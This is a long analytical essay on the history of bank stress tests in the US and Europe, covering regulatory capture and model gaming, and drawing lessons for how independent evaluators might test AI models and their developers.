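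*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) concluded that the test quelled the panic by supplying this information, but that rests on the large assumption that the panic was about missing information. The sample was also only 18 banks, and without the stand-in for expectations, the size of the shortfall explained almost nothing about the returns, so the finding depends heavily on that stand-in being a good one. The researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. Still, *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021), also from the Fed, found that investors treated US stress test results as signals of banks' resilience as well as news about future dividends.

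The study's widest gap in abnormal returns was between banks that later failed the test and banks that later passed, during the February clarification, ten weeks before the results came out. The cost of insuring the failing banks' debt against default also fell then relative to the others, by between 29 and 45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). It fell by a further 59 when the results came out. Some of the calm therefore came from the government's promises and would have come whatever the test found.

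### Where the line came from

A popular account holds that the 2009 shortfall was large enough to be credible and small enough not to alarm anyone, which is about right as a description of the outcome. Ten of the 19 banks failed, so the test did not look like a whitewash, and the $75 billion shortfall was below the $100–200 billion that analysts had been forecasting. The outcome does not show whether officials aimed for such a number.

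In its papers, the Federal Reserve explained that it looked at common equity because common shares absorb losses first and because it had long wanted them to make up most of a bank's Tier 1 capital. It noted that the legal minimum for Tier 1 capital was 4% and that it expected banks to stay well above this. It did not explain why it set the line for common equity at 4% rather than 3% or 5%.

The choice made a large difference. The figures below show how the final shortfalls would change if the common equity threshold moved by one percentage point of each bank's risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008. They are approximate because the Fed also added some assets that it expected to come onto the banks' books.

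| Line for common equity | Banks short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 6 | about $33 billion |
| 4% (actual) | 10 | $75 billion |
| 5% | at least 10 | at least $124 billion |

A pass mark one percentage point higher would have put the total capital shortfall within the forecast range, while one a point lower might have made the test look like the whitewash sceptics expected.

An outsider also cannot rule out that regulators chose the 4% pass mark after seeing what it would produce, since they had held the banks' own estimates since early March. In its April paper, the Federal Reserve wrote that supervisors examined a range of indicators, and it gave no numerical pass mark. The public learned the mark on 7 May, together with the scores. Nothing in the two papers shows that regulators chose it to fit the results. One analyst cited by Peristiani and colleagues inferred from the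 April paper that regulators were setting a different standard for each bank according to its risk. That inference was wrong, because regulators applied the same two ratios to all 19 banks in the May paper. Guesses about why they chose 4% deserve similar caution.

The drop from $185 billion to $75 billion is better documented. Citigroup accounts for $87 billion of the $110 billion reduction. Of that $87 billion, $58 billion was under a heading that included an offer to swap preferred shares for common ones, which brings in no new money but makes the bank's capital better at absorbing losses. Not all the adjustments helped the banks. GMAC's shortfall, for example, rose from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion. But the regulators told the banks their initial results in late April and based the adjustments partly on information the banks supplied. Each bank therefore had about two weeks to dispute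 its result before the public saw it, and a strong incentive to do so. AI developers who see an evaluator's draft before publication are in the same position.

### Why bad news was safe to publish

Announcing that a bank is short of capital can cause it to fail. Suppose a bank has assets that will eventually pay $100 billion but would bring in only $85 billion in a hurried sale. It owes $92 billion to lenders who can demand their money at any time. The bank can repay them all if they wait, but if they all withdraw at once, it has to sell quickly and cannot pay the last of them. Each lender who hears bad news therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others, and the bank may fail even though its assets were worth more than its debts.

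Now suppose the government credibly promises $8 billion if the bank needs it. Even after a hurried sale, the bank would have $93 billion, enough to pay everyone, so nobody gains by leaving first. If nobody leaves, the government may never have to pay.

The US Treasury made a promise of this kind through its Capital Assistance Program, announced with the test. A bank that could not raise the money privately could sell the Treasury preferred shares that would convert into common shares only as needed. Banks could also exchange for these the preferred shares that the Treasury had bought earlier in the crisis, of which the 19 firms had issued $216 billion. The Treasury closed the programme in November 2009 without investing anything through it, though GMAC received further government money by another route.

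Withholding information about banks also does harm. If investors can't tell sound banks from unsound ones, they offer all of them the same poor terms, and sound banks may prefer to stop raising money and lending. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the market for used cars. In *Runs versus Lemons*, Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) modelled a government for which disclosure relieves the lemons problem but can start runs. A fiscal backstop (public money held ready for weak banks) reduces the danger of runs, so the government can disclose more. Their model implies that governments with strong finances are more likely to run informative tests, and that they can end up spending less than poorer ones, for much the same reason that the $8 billion promise above may cost nothing.

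Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner studied another drawback of disclosure. Banks can insure one another against bad luck only while nobody knows which of them will be unlucky, and a test that reveals this too early ends the arrangement. In their model, the benefits of disclosure outweigh this drawback mainly when confidence in the whole industry is already low, as it was in 2009.

### How little a believed pass can mean

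The public may believe a pass and still learn very little from it. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed the theory behind this, which they call Bayesian persuasion.

Out of 100 firms, 60 are sound and 40 are unsound. The public knows these proportions but doesn't know which firms are sound. The public will trust a firm only if it has at least a 75% chance of being sound, so without a test the public trusts none. A tester who knows which firms are sound wants the public to trust as many firms as possible.

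If the tester passes every firm, the public learns nothing from a pass and ignores it. If the tester passes only the sound firms, the public trusts those 60. The tester can get more firms trusted by also passing some unsound ones, chosen at random. If *x* unsound firms pass, the chance that a passing firm is sound is 60 / (60 + *x*), which is at least 75% as long as *x* is no more than 20. The tester therefore passes 80 firms, including half of the unsound ones, and the public trusts all 80.

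To measure the harm to the public, suppose the public gains 1 point by trusting a sound firm and loses 3 by trusting an unsound one. These values produce the 75% requirement, because the expected gain and loss are equal when a firm has a 75% chance of being sound.

| Rule | Firms passed | Unsound firms passed | Chance a passing firm is sound | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only sound firms | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
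| Pass as many as the public will trust | 80 | 20 | 75% | 0 |
| Pass every firm | 100 | 40 | 60% | 0 (it trusts none) |

Under the middle rule, the public gains 60 points from the sound firms and loses 60 on the unsound ones, so it is no better off than if there had been no test. Yet the public is calm and behaving rationally, and nobody has lied to it. All the benefit has gone to the tester and the 20 unsound firms.

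The example assumes that the tester identifies unsound firms perfectly, announces its rule in advance and keeps to it, even though it would like to pass a few more firms once people trust the result. It also assumes that the public knows the rule and the 60% figure and does the arithmetic correctly, that the test has only two grades, and that firms do not change their behaviour because of it. Real tests break most of these assumptions. If the tester can secretly loosen its rule, for instance, a sensible public will expect this and stop trusting passes altogether.

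The test becomes more informative when the public demands more certainty. If people required a 90% chance that a passing firm was sound, the tester could pass only six or seven unsound firms. A government guarantee can have the opposite effect, which complicates the argument for backstops. If it reduces the loss from trusting an unsound firm from 3 points to 1, the public needs only a 50% chance that a firm is sound, and all 100 firms meet that requirement without any test. A backstop thus allows an honest tester to reveal more, but it also allows a tester who mainly wants calm to reveal nothing.

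The 2009 test does not look much like the middle rule, although the regulators did want calm. They failed more than half of the banks and published the size of each shortfall and the losses behind it. Peristiani and colleagues found that the news was in the sizes. A tester following the middle rule would have had to publish only pass or fail, because detailed figures would have exposed the unsound banks it had passed. This is a good reason to insist on published scores in AI evaluation and to be wary of any certificate without them.

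### A stress test for AI models

The 2009 test is an attractive model for AI. Supporters argue that a politically independent public body can test every large firm against the same scenario, keep the details secret so that firms cannot prepare, and impose serious consequences on those that fail. Other countries copied the American test without a treaty (though the first European versions went badly), which suggests that strict testing need not lead countries to compete by weakening their rules. Supporters also expect governments to act on AI only after a crisis, as they did with banks.

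Some of this carries over well to AI evaluation. Peristiani and colleagues note that testing all the banks at once may have helped supervisors challenge implausible claims by any one of them, and that using staff from several agencies may have reduced the risk of capture. A panel of evaluators could test every developer's current models in the same month, using the same tasks and scoring rules. Developers could not then shop for an evaluator, and an unusually low score on a dangerous ability would stand out.

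The 2009 test limited gaming by basing the banks' loan estimates on their balance sheets from 31 December 2008, six weeks before anyone announced a test. By then, a bank could not change the loans it had already made. Secrecy is a weaker lesson from 2009 than it appears, because the regulators gave the banks both scenarios and the expected loss ranges at the start. An AI evaluator could copy the use of an earlier date by testing a version of the model that the developer saved before learning what the test would cover, then checking that the released version behaves the same way.

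The regulators also had powers that AI evaluators lack. They could send people into a bank, demand data on individual loans, and replace the bank's estimate with their own. SecureBio did not even get all the time with Astra that OpenAI had agreed to, and independence from politicians would not have helped it much.

The remedy is the hardest part of the stress test to copy. Capital works on any bank, whatever is wrong with its loans, and a regulator can calculate how much to add. Dangerous models have no equivalent remedy. A government could offer a failing developer help with security, computing power for safety research, or a contract to use the model in a closed setting while the public release waits. Compensation for the delay would most resemble the Treasury's promise of capital, since it would reduce the developer's reason to hide or dispute a bad result. It would also pay companies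 for building dangerous models, so any such offer should come on ungenerous terms. The Treasury's capital diluted existing shareholders, which gave banks a reason to look for private money first.

Publishing a bad result for a bank can set off a run by its lenders, while publishing one for an AI model mainly hurts the developer's sales. But it may also help criminals identify which model is worth stealing or misusing. This is a reason to withhold some technical details until the problem is fixed, but not the verdict.

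Like the 2009 announcement, OpenAI's disclosure about Astra presented the bad result and the remedy together. The resemblance is superficial, because outsiders could count the capital a bank had raised but had to take OpenAI's word that its safeguards were sufficient. The banks also had six months to raise the capital while staying open, which was reasonable because the shortfall would matter only if the recession got worse. A released model can do harm on its first day, so for AI the repair period should come before release.

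Help with a bioweapon and skill at hacking have no common unit, whereas a capital ratio converts mortgage, credit card and trading losses into dollars and adds them up. One candidate is expected harm in lives or money, but nobody can yet put a reliable probability on such events, while the Fed had records of bank losses going back to the 1920s. Time horizons give a single number for ability, but that number can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

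Those all measure danger, whereas a capital ratio measures the buffer against it. The closest equivalent for AI might be the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards, such as the number of hours a skilled team needs to get forbidden help from it. More capable models would have to meet a higher requirement. Evaluators can measure this effort, and developers can increase it by improving the safeguards. The main weakness is that one published trick can reduce the figure from hundreds of hours to a few minutes for everybody, while a bank's capital seldom disappears overnight.

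An AI regime also doesn't need to combine everything into one number. The banks had to meet two thresholds, and nearly all the information came from the second. A model could similarly be required to meet separate thresholds for biology, hacking and deception, and fail if it missed any of them. This would lose the other useful property of the capital ratio, from which each bank knew exactly how much capital it had to add to pass.

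## Stress tests that passed institutions shortly before they failed

Knowing exactly how much capital it needs helps a firm only if the figure is calculated soundly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies, passed a government stress test in all 24 quarters it was in force, the last ending on 30 June 2008. On 6 September the government judged both insolvent and took control of them.

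Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to write the test. When it came into force in 2002, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag wrote in a series called *Fannie Mae Papers* that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero".

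The size of the rescue is given as either $187.5 billion or $191.5 billion, and each figure is correct for its date. *Quarterly Draws on Treasury Commitments to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2023), from OFHEO's successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), shows that the companies had drawn $187.5 billion from the Treasury by 2012, only $13.8 billion of it in 2008. Another $4 billion in March 2018 brought the total to $191.5 billion. The companies have since paid the Treasury more in dividends than they drew, just over $301 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*, but the test was meant to make a rescue unnecessary.

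### A model from the 1990s

OFHEO had to check that each company could keep positive capital through ten years of bad housing conditions and a large rise or fall in interest rates. It then added 30% to the capital requirement for management and operational risk. The test centred on a statistical model of how many borrowers would default each quarter. OFHEO fitted the model to mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never refitted it.

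Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. In a model of this type, each feature of a loan has a coefficient, and the gap between two coefficients gives the approximate relative risk of default. OFHEO's coefficient was 0.233 for loans above 90% of the home's value and −1.150 for loans of 60% or less:

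relative risk ≈ e^(0.233 + 1.150) ≈ 4

In the model, the larger loans were about four times as likely to default as the smaller ones. When the researchers refitted it to data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16.

They also ran the original model with the true path of house prices and interest rates, to rule out a mild scenario as the cause of its errors. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

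By law, the companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. The comparison below uses OFHEO's own stress scenario and shows when each version of the model would have projected losses above that level.

| Model | First quarter with losses above 0.45% | Estimated losses at the time of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
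| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with more information | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The extra information covered credit scores, missing paperwork, local unemployment and county house prices. Unemployment and county prices made most of the difference.

### Mild prices and missing loans

OFHEO's scenario repeated the house-price changes in a group of south-central states between 1984 and 1993. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell by 11% from peak to trough, whereas the national fall after 2006 was almost 18%. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so new loans in the scenario did not face falling prices when they were most at risk. With the actual fall in prices and the best of the three models, estimated losses would have reached 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

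Frame and colleagues criticise the scenario's ten quarters of rising house prices but not its 11% fall. No national fall as large as 18% had occurred since records began, and the credit rating agencies did not expect one. A scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure could also have made mortgages so expensive that the cost exceeded the savings.

OFHEO's test also counted only the loans that the companies already had on the day of the test, a gap that a harsher scenario would not have fixed. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test at the start of 2006 would have missed them. Even the improved model implied that the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers rightly find implausible. But including future loans requires guessing how many there will be and how risky they will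 be. Congress's audit office advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave them out because any such assumptions would be "inherently speculative". An evaluator who tests one version of an AI model and says nothing about the next also leaves out future risks.

### A test that anyone could run

The 1992 law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", and the agency published every equation and coefficient. After that, any change to the model required public notice, a comment period, clearance by other agencies and republication. The companies could also see which risks the model missed. Frame and colleagues argue that this would have allowed the companies to take those risks, but do not show that they did so on purpose.

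Disclosure also helped, because it let outsiders rebuild the model and find the fault. The greater harm came from how hard the model was to change once it was public. A regulator could avoid much of that harm by refitting the model every year under a standing rule and publishing each version after use.

### Why OFHEO left the model alone

Bad modelling explains why the test missed the danger, but not why a regulator would go six years without updating the model while the mortgage market changed rapidly.

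Part of the answer is political. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and their employees gave another $16.5 million to campaigns. OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year. After it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget authorisation for 2005 made the money conditional on replacing its director, Armando Falcon. Unlike bank regulators, OFHEO could not set minimum capital standards or close a failed company. Frame and colleagues conclude that Congress deliberately made the agency weak.

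This is strong evidence that the companies had the means and the motive to capture their regulator. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nothing in it suggests that the companies asked OFHEO to leave the coefficients alone, or that staff proposed an update and backed down. OFHEO was also willing to confront Fannie Mae, and forced it to correct its accounts. The corrected figures put Fannie Mae below the separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003, and barely above the stress-test requirement in 2003.

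On balance, the test failed because its model was bad and political pressure made the model hard to fix. Capture probably contributed, most plausibly through the 1992 law and the annual budget. The innocent explanation is that a small, underfunded agency followed a restrictive law and made the same mistakes as the rest of the industry. However, OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006 without refitting the model, which counts against this explanation because it shows that changes were possible.

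An earlier warning would have forced the companies to raise a great deal of capital quickly or cut back on mortgages, which could have made the crisis worse.

### Europe's tests of 2010 and 2011

European regulators published their first bank-by-bank stress test results in July 2010, when investors doubted whether Greece and several other governments could repay their debts. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) covered 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion.

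The pass mark was Tier 1 capital of 6% of risk-weighted assets, against a legal minimum of 4%. The adverse scenario was mild. It assumed that the EU economy, which had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009, would not grow in 2010 and would shrink by 0.4% in 2011.

A new body, the European Banking Authority, ran the next test. It used a narrower definition of capital, core Tier 1, and set the pass mark at 5%. According to its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report*, eight of 90 banks fell short by a total of €2.5 billion.

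Several banks that passed soon needed public help:

| Bank | Result in the adverse scenario | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks | 6.5% in 2010 (line 6%) | The Irish state took control in December 2010 |
| Dexia (Belgium and France) | 10.9% in 2010 (line 6%); above 10% in 2011 (line 5%) | Governments broke it up and guaranteed its debts in October 2011 |
| Caja Madrid's group, later Bankia (Spain) | 6.3% in 2010 (line 6%) | The Spanish state nationalised it in May 2012 |

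Bank of Ireland also passed in 2010, with 7.1%. Four months later, Ireland needed a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks. According to the 2011 report, the three Irish banks in that year's test would together have ended the adverse scenario at −0.1% without the capital added in early 2011.

The Irish banks and Dexia exposed different weaknesses in the stress tests. The Irish banks had made bad property loans, and the 2010 test had understated the losses. Dexia had plenty of capital on paper but relied on short-term borrowing that it could no longer get. The 2010 test did not directly examine whether banks could keep borrowing. The 2011 test covered rising borrowing costs but again judged banks on capital alone. Allied Irish Banks might have failed a test with a higher capital threshold, but Dexia would have passed at almost any threshold the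 regulators could have chosen.

### The default nobody could assume

Banks value the government bonds in their trading book at market prices, and usually expect to hold those in their banking book until the government repays them. In the 2010 stress tests, regulators applied losses from falling bond prices only to the trading book. interest.co.nz reported assumed losses of 23% on Greek bonds, 14% on Portuguese, 12.3% on Spanish and 4.7% on German.

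Whether the test applied losses to all of a bank's Greek bonds or only to those in its trading book could decide whether the bank passed. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and, after the rest of the scenario, capital equal to 8% of them. It owns €10 billion of Greek bonds, including €1 billion in its trading book. A 23% loss on the trading-book bonds alone costs €230 million and leaves capital at about 7.8%. The same loss on all the bonds costs €2.3 billion and leaves capital at 5.7%, below the 6% needed to pass.

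Ignoring price falls in the banking book is reasonable if the government repays in full, so the method assumed that no government would default. In 2011 banks also had to set aside more money against bonds in the banking book, but the test kept this assumption. The European Banking Authority described its scenario as "in line with the commitment of the European Union" to prevent a member state from defaulting. In March 2012 Greece imposed a loss of more than half the face value on private holders of its bonds.

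Critics immediately objected that the 2011 European bank stress test left out a Greek default, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. *Stress Test Puts Banks' Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (Insurance Journal, 2011) reported that European bank shares fell by 2.1% on the first trading day after the results, to their lowest level in two years. It put the extra capital needed under realistic bond losses at €40 billion or more, at least 16 times the official shortfall. Analysts could run harsher tests because the authority had published each bank's holdings in unusual detail. Regulators who cannot publicly test for the worst case can still publish the data that others need to do so.

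There was a good argument for the political limit on what the tests could assume. If an official European body had assumed a Greek default while governments were promising to prevent one, it might have started a run on Greek banks. Europe also had no common fund like the one the US Treasury offered in 2009, so a bank that failed the test had to depend on its own government, and some of those governments were the reason people doubted the banks. This fits the model by Faria-e-Castro and colleagues in which governments with weak finances run less informative tests.

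### Supervisors marking their own banks

In both tests the banks calculated their own losses, and their national supervisors checked them before the European body compared the results. In 2011, three rounds of checks changed some results materially. But the European Banking Authority relied on national supervisors to judge matters such as loan quality, and it said in its report that it was not responsible for errors in the underlying data.

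A national supervisor that reported a large shortfall would be leaving its own government to pay for it, and admitting that it had let the shortfall build up. Leniency could produce the pattern in the 2010 results, where ten banks ended between 6.0% and 6.4%, just above the pass mark, and only one ended between 5.5% and 5.9%. The pattern has harmless explanations too. Banks near the pass mark had good reason to raise just enough capital to clear it, and there will always be fewer banks at the weak end of the range than near the middle.

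The European body couldn't publish every result of its 2011 test. The German bank Helaba withdrew at the last moment after failing, according to the financial blog Credit Writedowns' *2011 EU wide stress test results*, so the published results cover only 90 of the 91 banks that started.

The political limit on the scenario is the best-supported explanation for the European failures, because the authority acknowledged it in writing. Poor modelling accounts for Dexia. Capture, in which banks pressed national supervisors to accept flattering figures, is plausible because the supervisors had a conflict of interest. But a supervisor protecting its government's budget would behave in much the same way without pressure from banks. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) also gives some evidence against leniency, noting that the 2011 test applied tougher economic and property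 assumptions to some Irish and Greek banks.

### Was the 2014 test really stricter?

In October 2014, 24 of 123 European banks failed a new stress test, with a combined shortfall of €24.2 billion, compared with eight failures and a €2.5 billion shortfall in 2011. Much of the difference comes from when regulators stopped counting new capital, rather than from a stricter test.

The 2014 figures exclude capital that banks raised after the end of 2013, while the headline 2011 figures include capital raised up to the end of April 2011. Without that capital, 20 of the 90 banks would have failed in 2011, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. On this basis, the failure rate was 22% in 2011 and 20% in 2014. With the new capital included, the shortfall was €2.5 billion in 2011 and €9.5 billion in 2014. The comparison is rough because the 2014 test used a different definition of capital and a pass mark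 of 5.5%.

It also shows a benefit of the 2011 test. Banks knew that a test was coming and added about €50 billion of capital in four months, some of it from governments, which moved twelve of them from a fail to a pass. A test can do much of its good before the results are published, provided that banks fear failing it.

The real improvement in 2014 was more reliable starting figures. Before becoming the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks, the European Central Bank carried out an asset quality review, which checked whether banks had valued their loans and other assets correctly. An error in a bank's accounts carries through to its stress test result. Suppose a bank reports capital of 9% and the scenario reduces that by three percentage points. The bank ends at 6% and passes a 5.5% threshold. If a review finds that its loans are overvalued by one percentage point of capital,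 the same scenario leaves it at 5%, and it fails.

The central bank took over supervision nine days after the results came out. It had more reason to be strict than the national supervisors had had, because it would soon be responsible for any problem it missed and wasn't to blame for any it found. The case doesn't isolate the effect of that motive, because the review, the scenario and the pass line all changed at once.

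AI evaluators rarely have an equivalent of the asset quality review. METR, for example, relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. An equivalent review would check those scores before anyone drew conclusions from them.

### A test without a pass mark

In 2016 the European Banking Authority dropped the pass mark. It published each bank's capital ratio under stress, and left supervisors to use the figures in the annual reviews that set each bank's capital requirement. A single pass mark makes less sense when requirements differ, and a bank at 5.4% is hardly more dangerous than one at 5.6%. A pass mark also gives banks more reason to aim for a result just above it.

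The change also suited any government that would have had to help a failing bank, though that is not evidence that governments asked for it. The published scores still exposed the weakest banks. Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an Italian bank that had passed in 2010 with 6.2%, ended the 2016 scenario with negative capital, so it was clearly in trouble even without an official fail. But the score triggered no automatic consequence, and the Italian state took another year to recapitalise the bank.

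## Resident bank examiners and the loosening of the US stress test

US regulators watch the largest banks all year, whereas the European Central Bank's asset quality review was a one-off inspection of banks' loan files. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assign a team of examiners to each of these firms, and many of the examiners have traditionally worked in the bank's own offices. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it now admits with examiners of this kind.

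Resident examiners read internal risk reports and meet managers regularly, so they can learn which trading desk is growing fast, whose figures other staff distrust, and whether the bank has fixed what it promised to fix. An outsider with the same legal powers might never know which document to ask for. But residents also spend much of their working lives among the people they judge and need their cooperation to learn anything quickly, which makes what Kwak calls cultural capture more likely.

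### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly Fed staff. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), he wrote that a number of them thought supervisors deferred too much to banks, and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim also described a culture in which staff feared contradicting their superiors and the search for consensus watered down findings. He recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive.

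These insiders were criticising their own institution, which makes them fairly credible, but they were also explaining a disaster after the event. Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked outside the banks, so his report is good evidence of deference but weak evidence that working inside a bank caused it. Examiners who fear their boss, for instance, can soften their findings wherever they work.

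Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as part of a drive to recruit more specialists. She examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superior pointed out that Goldman published a conflicts policy on its website, but Segarra thought the policy inadequate. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. In a 2013 lawsuit she claimed that her superiors had pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her because she refused. The New York Fed rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed her solely for her performance.

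Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording her superior called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team asked questions about the deal but did not stop it. The recordings support Beim's account of a cautious culture, but they do not establish why the Fed fired her. The courts did not settle that question either. A federal judge dismissed her case in 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on protects people who report breaches of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance was only advisory. An appeals court agreed in 2015.

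### One bank, two supervisors

A better way to test whether the examiner affects the result is to have different examiners assess the same bank. Under US law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these rotations to compare the two. If supervisors chose which banks to visit, the tougher ones might simply visit weaker banks. The fixed schedule removes most of that problem. In simplified form, the comparison is:

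rating = the bank's usual rating + conditions at the time + β × (1 if the state examines, 0 if not)

Federal supervisors were systematically tougher than state supervisors and downgraded banks almost twice as often. State supervisors then partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors.

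Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid. This suggests that at least some of the leniency was a mistake, which couldn't be inferred from the ratings alone because federal supervisors might have been too harsh.

The study found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of jobs at banks. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained some of the gap. A state official who rates a bank leniently because the town needs its loans may sincerely believe this serves the public, so the study shows inconsistency more clearly than capture. It also covers periodic examinations, mostly of smaller banks, not the resident teams at the largest ones. Even so, few studies in any field isolate the evaluator's effect so well, and an AI regime could copy the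 design by rotating evaluators between developers on a schedule that neither side controls.

### Pressure from above

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors. The Fed's supervisors had already found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. According to the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

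Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, and show that they had followed due process. No written policy set these expectations, which staff had picked up from internal discussions and from watching colleagues. The pressure they described came from the Fed's own leadership, so moving their desks out of the bank would not have removed it.

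Barr was not a neutral judge, since he favoured stricter rules than his predecessor and had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, about eight months before the bank failed. The review also blamed the bank's managers first and criticised supervisors for underestimating the danger, so pressure from above is one cause among several. Policy has since moved further in the direction that worried Barr. In June 2026 he said regulators' proposals of the past year "considerably weaken bank regulation and supervision", according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Barr Warns of Risks Tied to Looser Wall Street Bank Rules* (2026).

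### From a pass mark to a capital buffer

Silicon Valley Bank had never undergone the Fed's own stress test. Congress had required the test every year for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but a 2018 law raised the threshold to $100 billion. The Fed then chose to test most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion only every other year. *Stressless “Stress” Tests for Wall Street’s Banks Endanger Main Street Families, Businesses* (2024), published by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, notes that regional banks had lobbied for the change. The Fed tested 34 banks in 2017 and 18 in 2019.

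Until 2019, a bank could pass the stress test's calculation and still fail the test if the Fed made a "qualitative objection" because it distrusted the bank's planning or data. The Fed could then restrict the bank's payments to shareholders. Citigroup failed this way in 2014, and Deutsche Bank's US business in 2018. The Fed dropped the objection for most banks in 2019 and promised to continue similar assessments in private. Tim Clark, a Better Markets expert, argued that banks would put less effort into their systems. That could also affect the calculation, because the Fed's models use data from the banks.

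In 2020 the Fed replaced the pass mark with a stress capital buffer, which each bank must hold on top of a 4.5% minimum:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (the fall in the capital ratio under stress + four quarters of planned dividends)

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the stress test and its dividends would lower it by another 0.5 percentage points, its buffer is 3.5%. Added to the 4.5% minimum, this means the bank must keep a ratio of at least 8%. The largest banks must also hold extra capital as a surcharge. A bank that uses part of its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

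This ties the consequence to the size of the problem, which a single pass mark cannot do, but it also makes a pass almost automatic. If the bank in the example held exactly 8% and faced the same scenario again, it would end at 5%, still above the minimum. It would fail only if the test became much harsher or the bank much riskier. The Fed also raised scores by no longer assuming that banks would keep growing and paying out all their planned dividends and buybacks during a recession.

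### Did influence buy an easier test?

Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023), in *Bank Stress Testing*, looked for capture by comparing banks to see whether the biggest and best-connected had easier tests. They found that the large trading banks, which a government would be least willing to let fail, faced the toughest tests. These banks responded with more cautious capital plans and still failed more often than others. Political and regulatory connections made no detectable difference.

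This is strong evidence against favouritism in the earlier tests. But a comparison between banks cannot detect a change that helps all of them, such as a milder scenario or the end of the qualitative fail. It also does not cover the period since the buffer replaced the pass mark. The industry as a whole may therefore have secured a gentler regime even if the Fed favoured no bank over another.

### The dispute over secret models

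The Fed published its scenarios and, from 2019, much about its methods, but not the full models. On 24 December 2024 five trade groups sued the Fed. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) reported that the groups wanted the public to be able to comment on the design of the tests and did not ask the court to abolish them.

The plaintiffs' case rests on due process. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before imposing it. The Fed's models determine how much capital a bank must hold, so the banks argue that the models are effectively rules. According to Banking Dive, the plaintiffs complained that the Fed adopted them "in secret" and that the resulting requirements fluctuated without explanation. Without seeing the model, a bank cannot show that the Fed has misjudged its loans. Secrecy also protects the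 Fed from embarrassment, because outside researchers cannot find mistakes in its models the way Frame and colleagues found them in OFHEO's.

Barr, by then an ordinary Fed governor, made the opposing case in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He predicted that banks would exploit the published models. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a real recession, but the model predicts only 4% for the second kind. A bank that moves $50 billion from the first to the second halves its projected loss on that money, from $4 billion to $2 billion, without becoming any safer. If many banks make the same move, they will all be exposed to the same error in the model.

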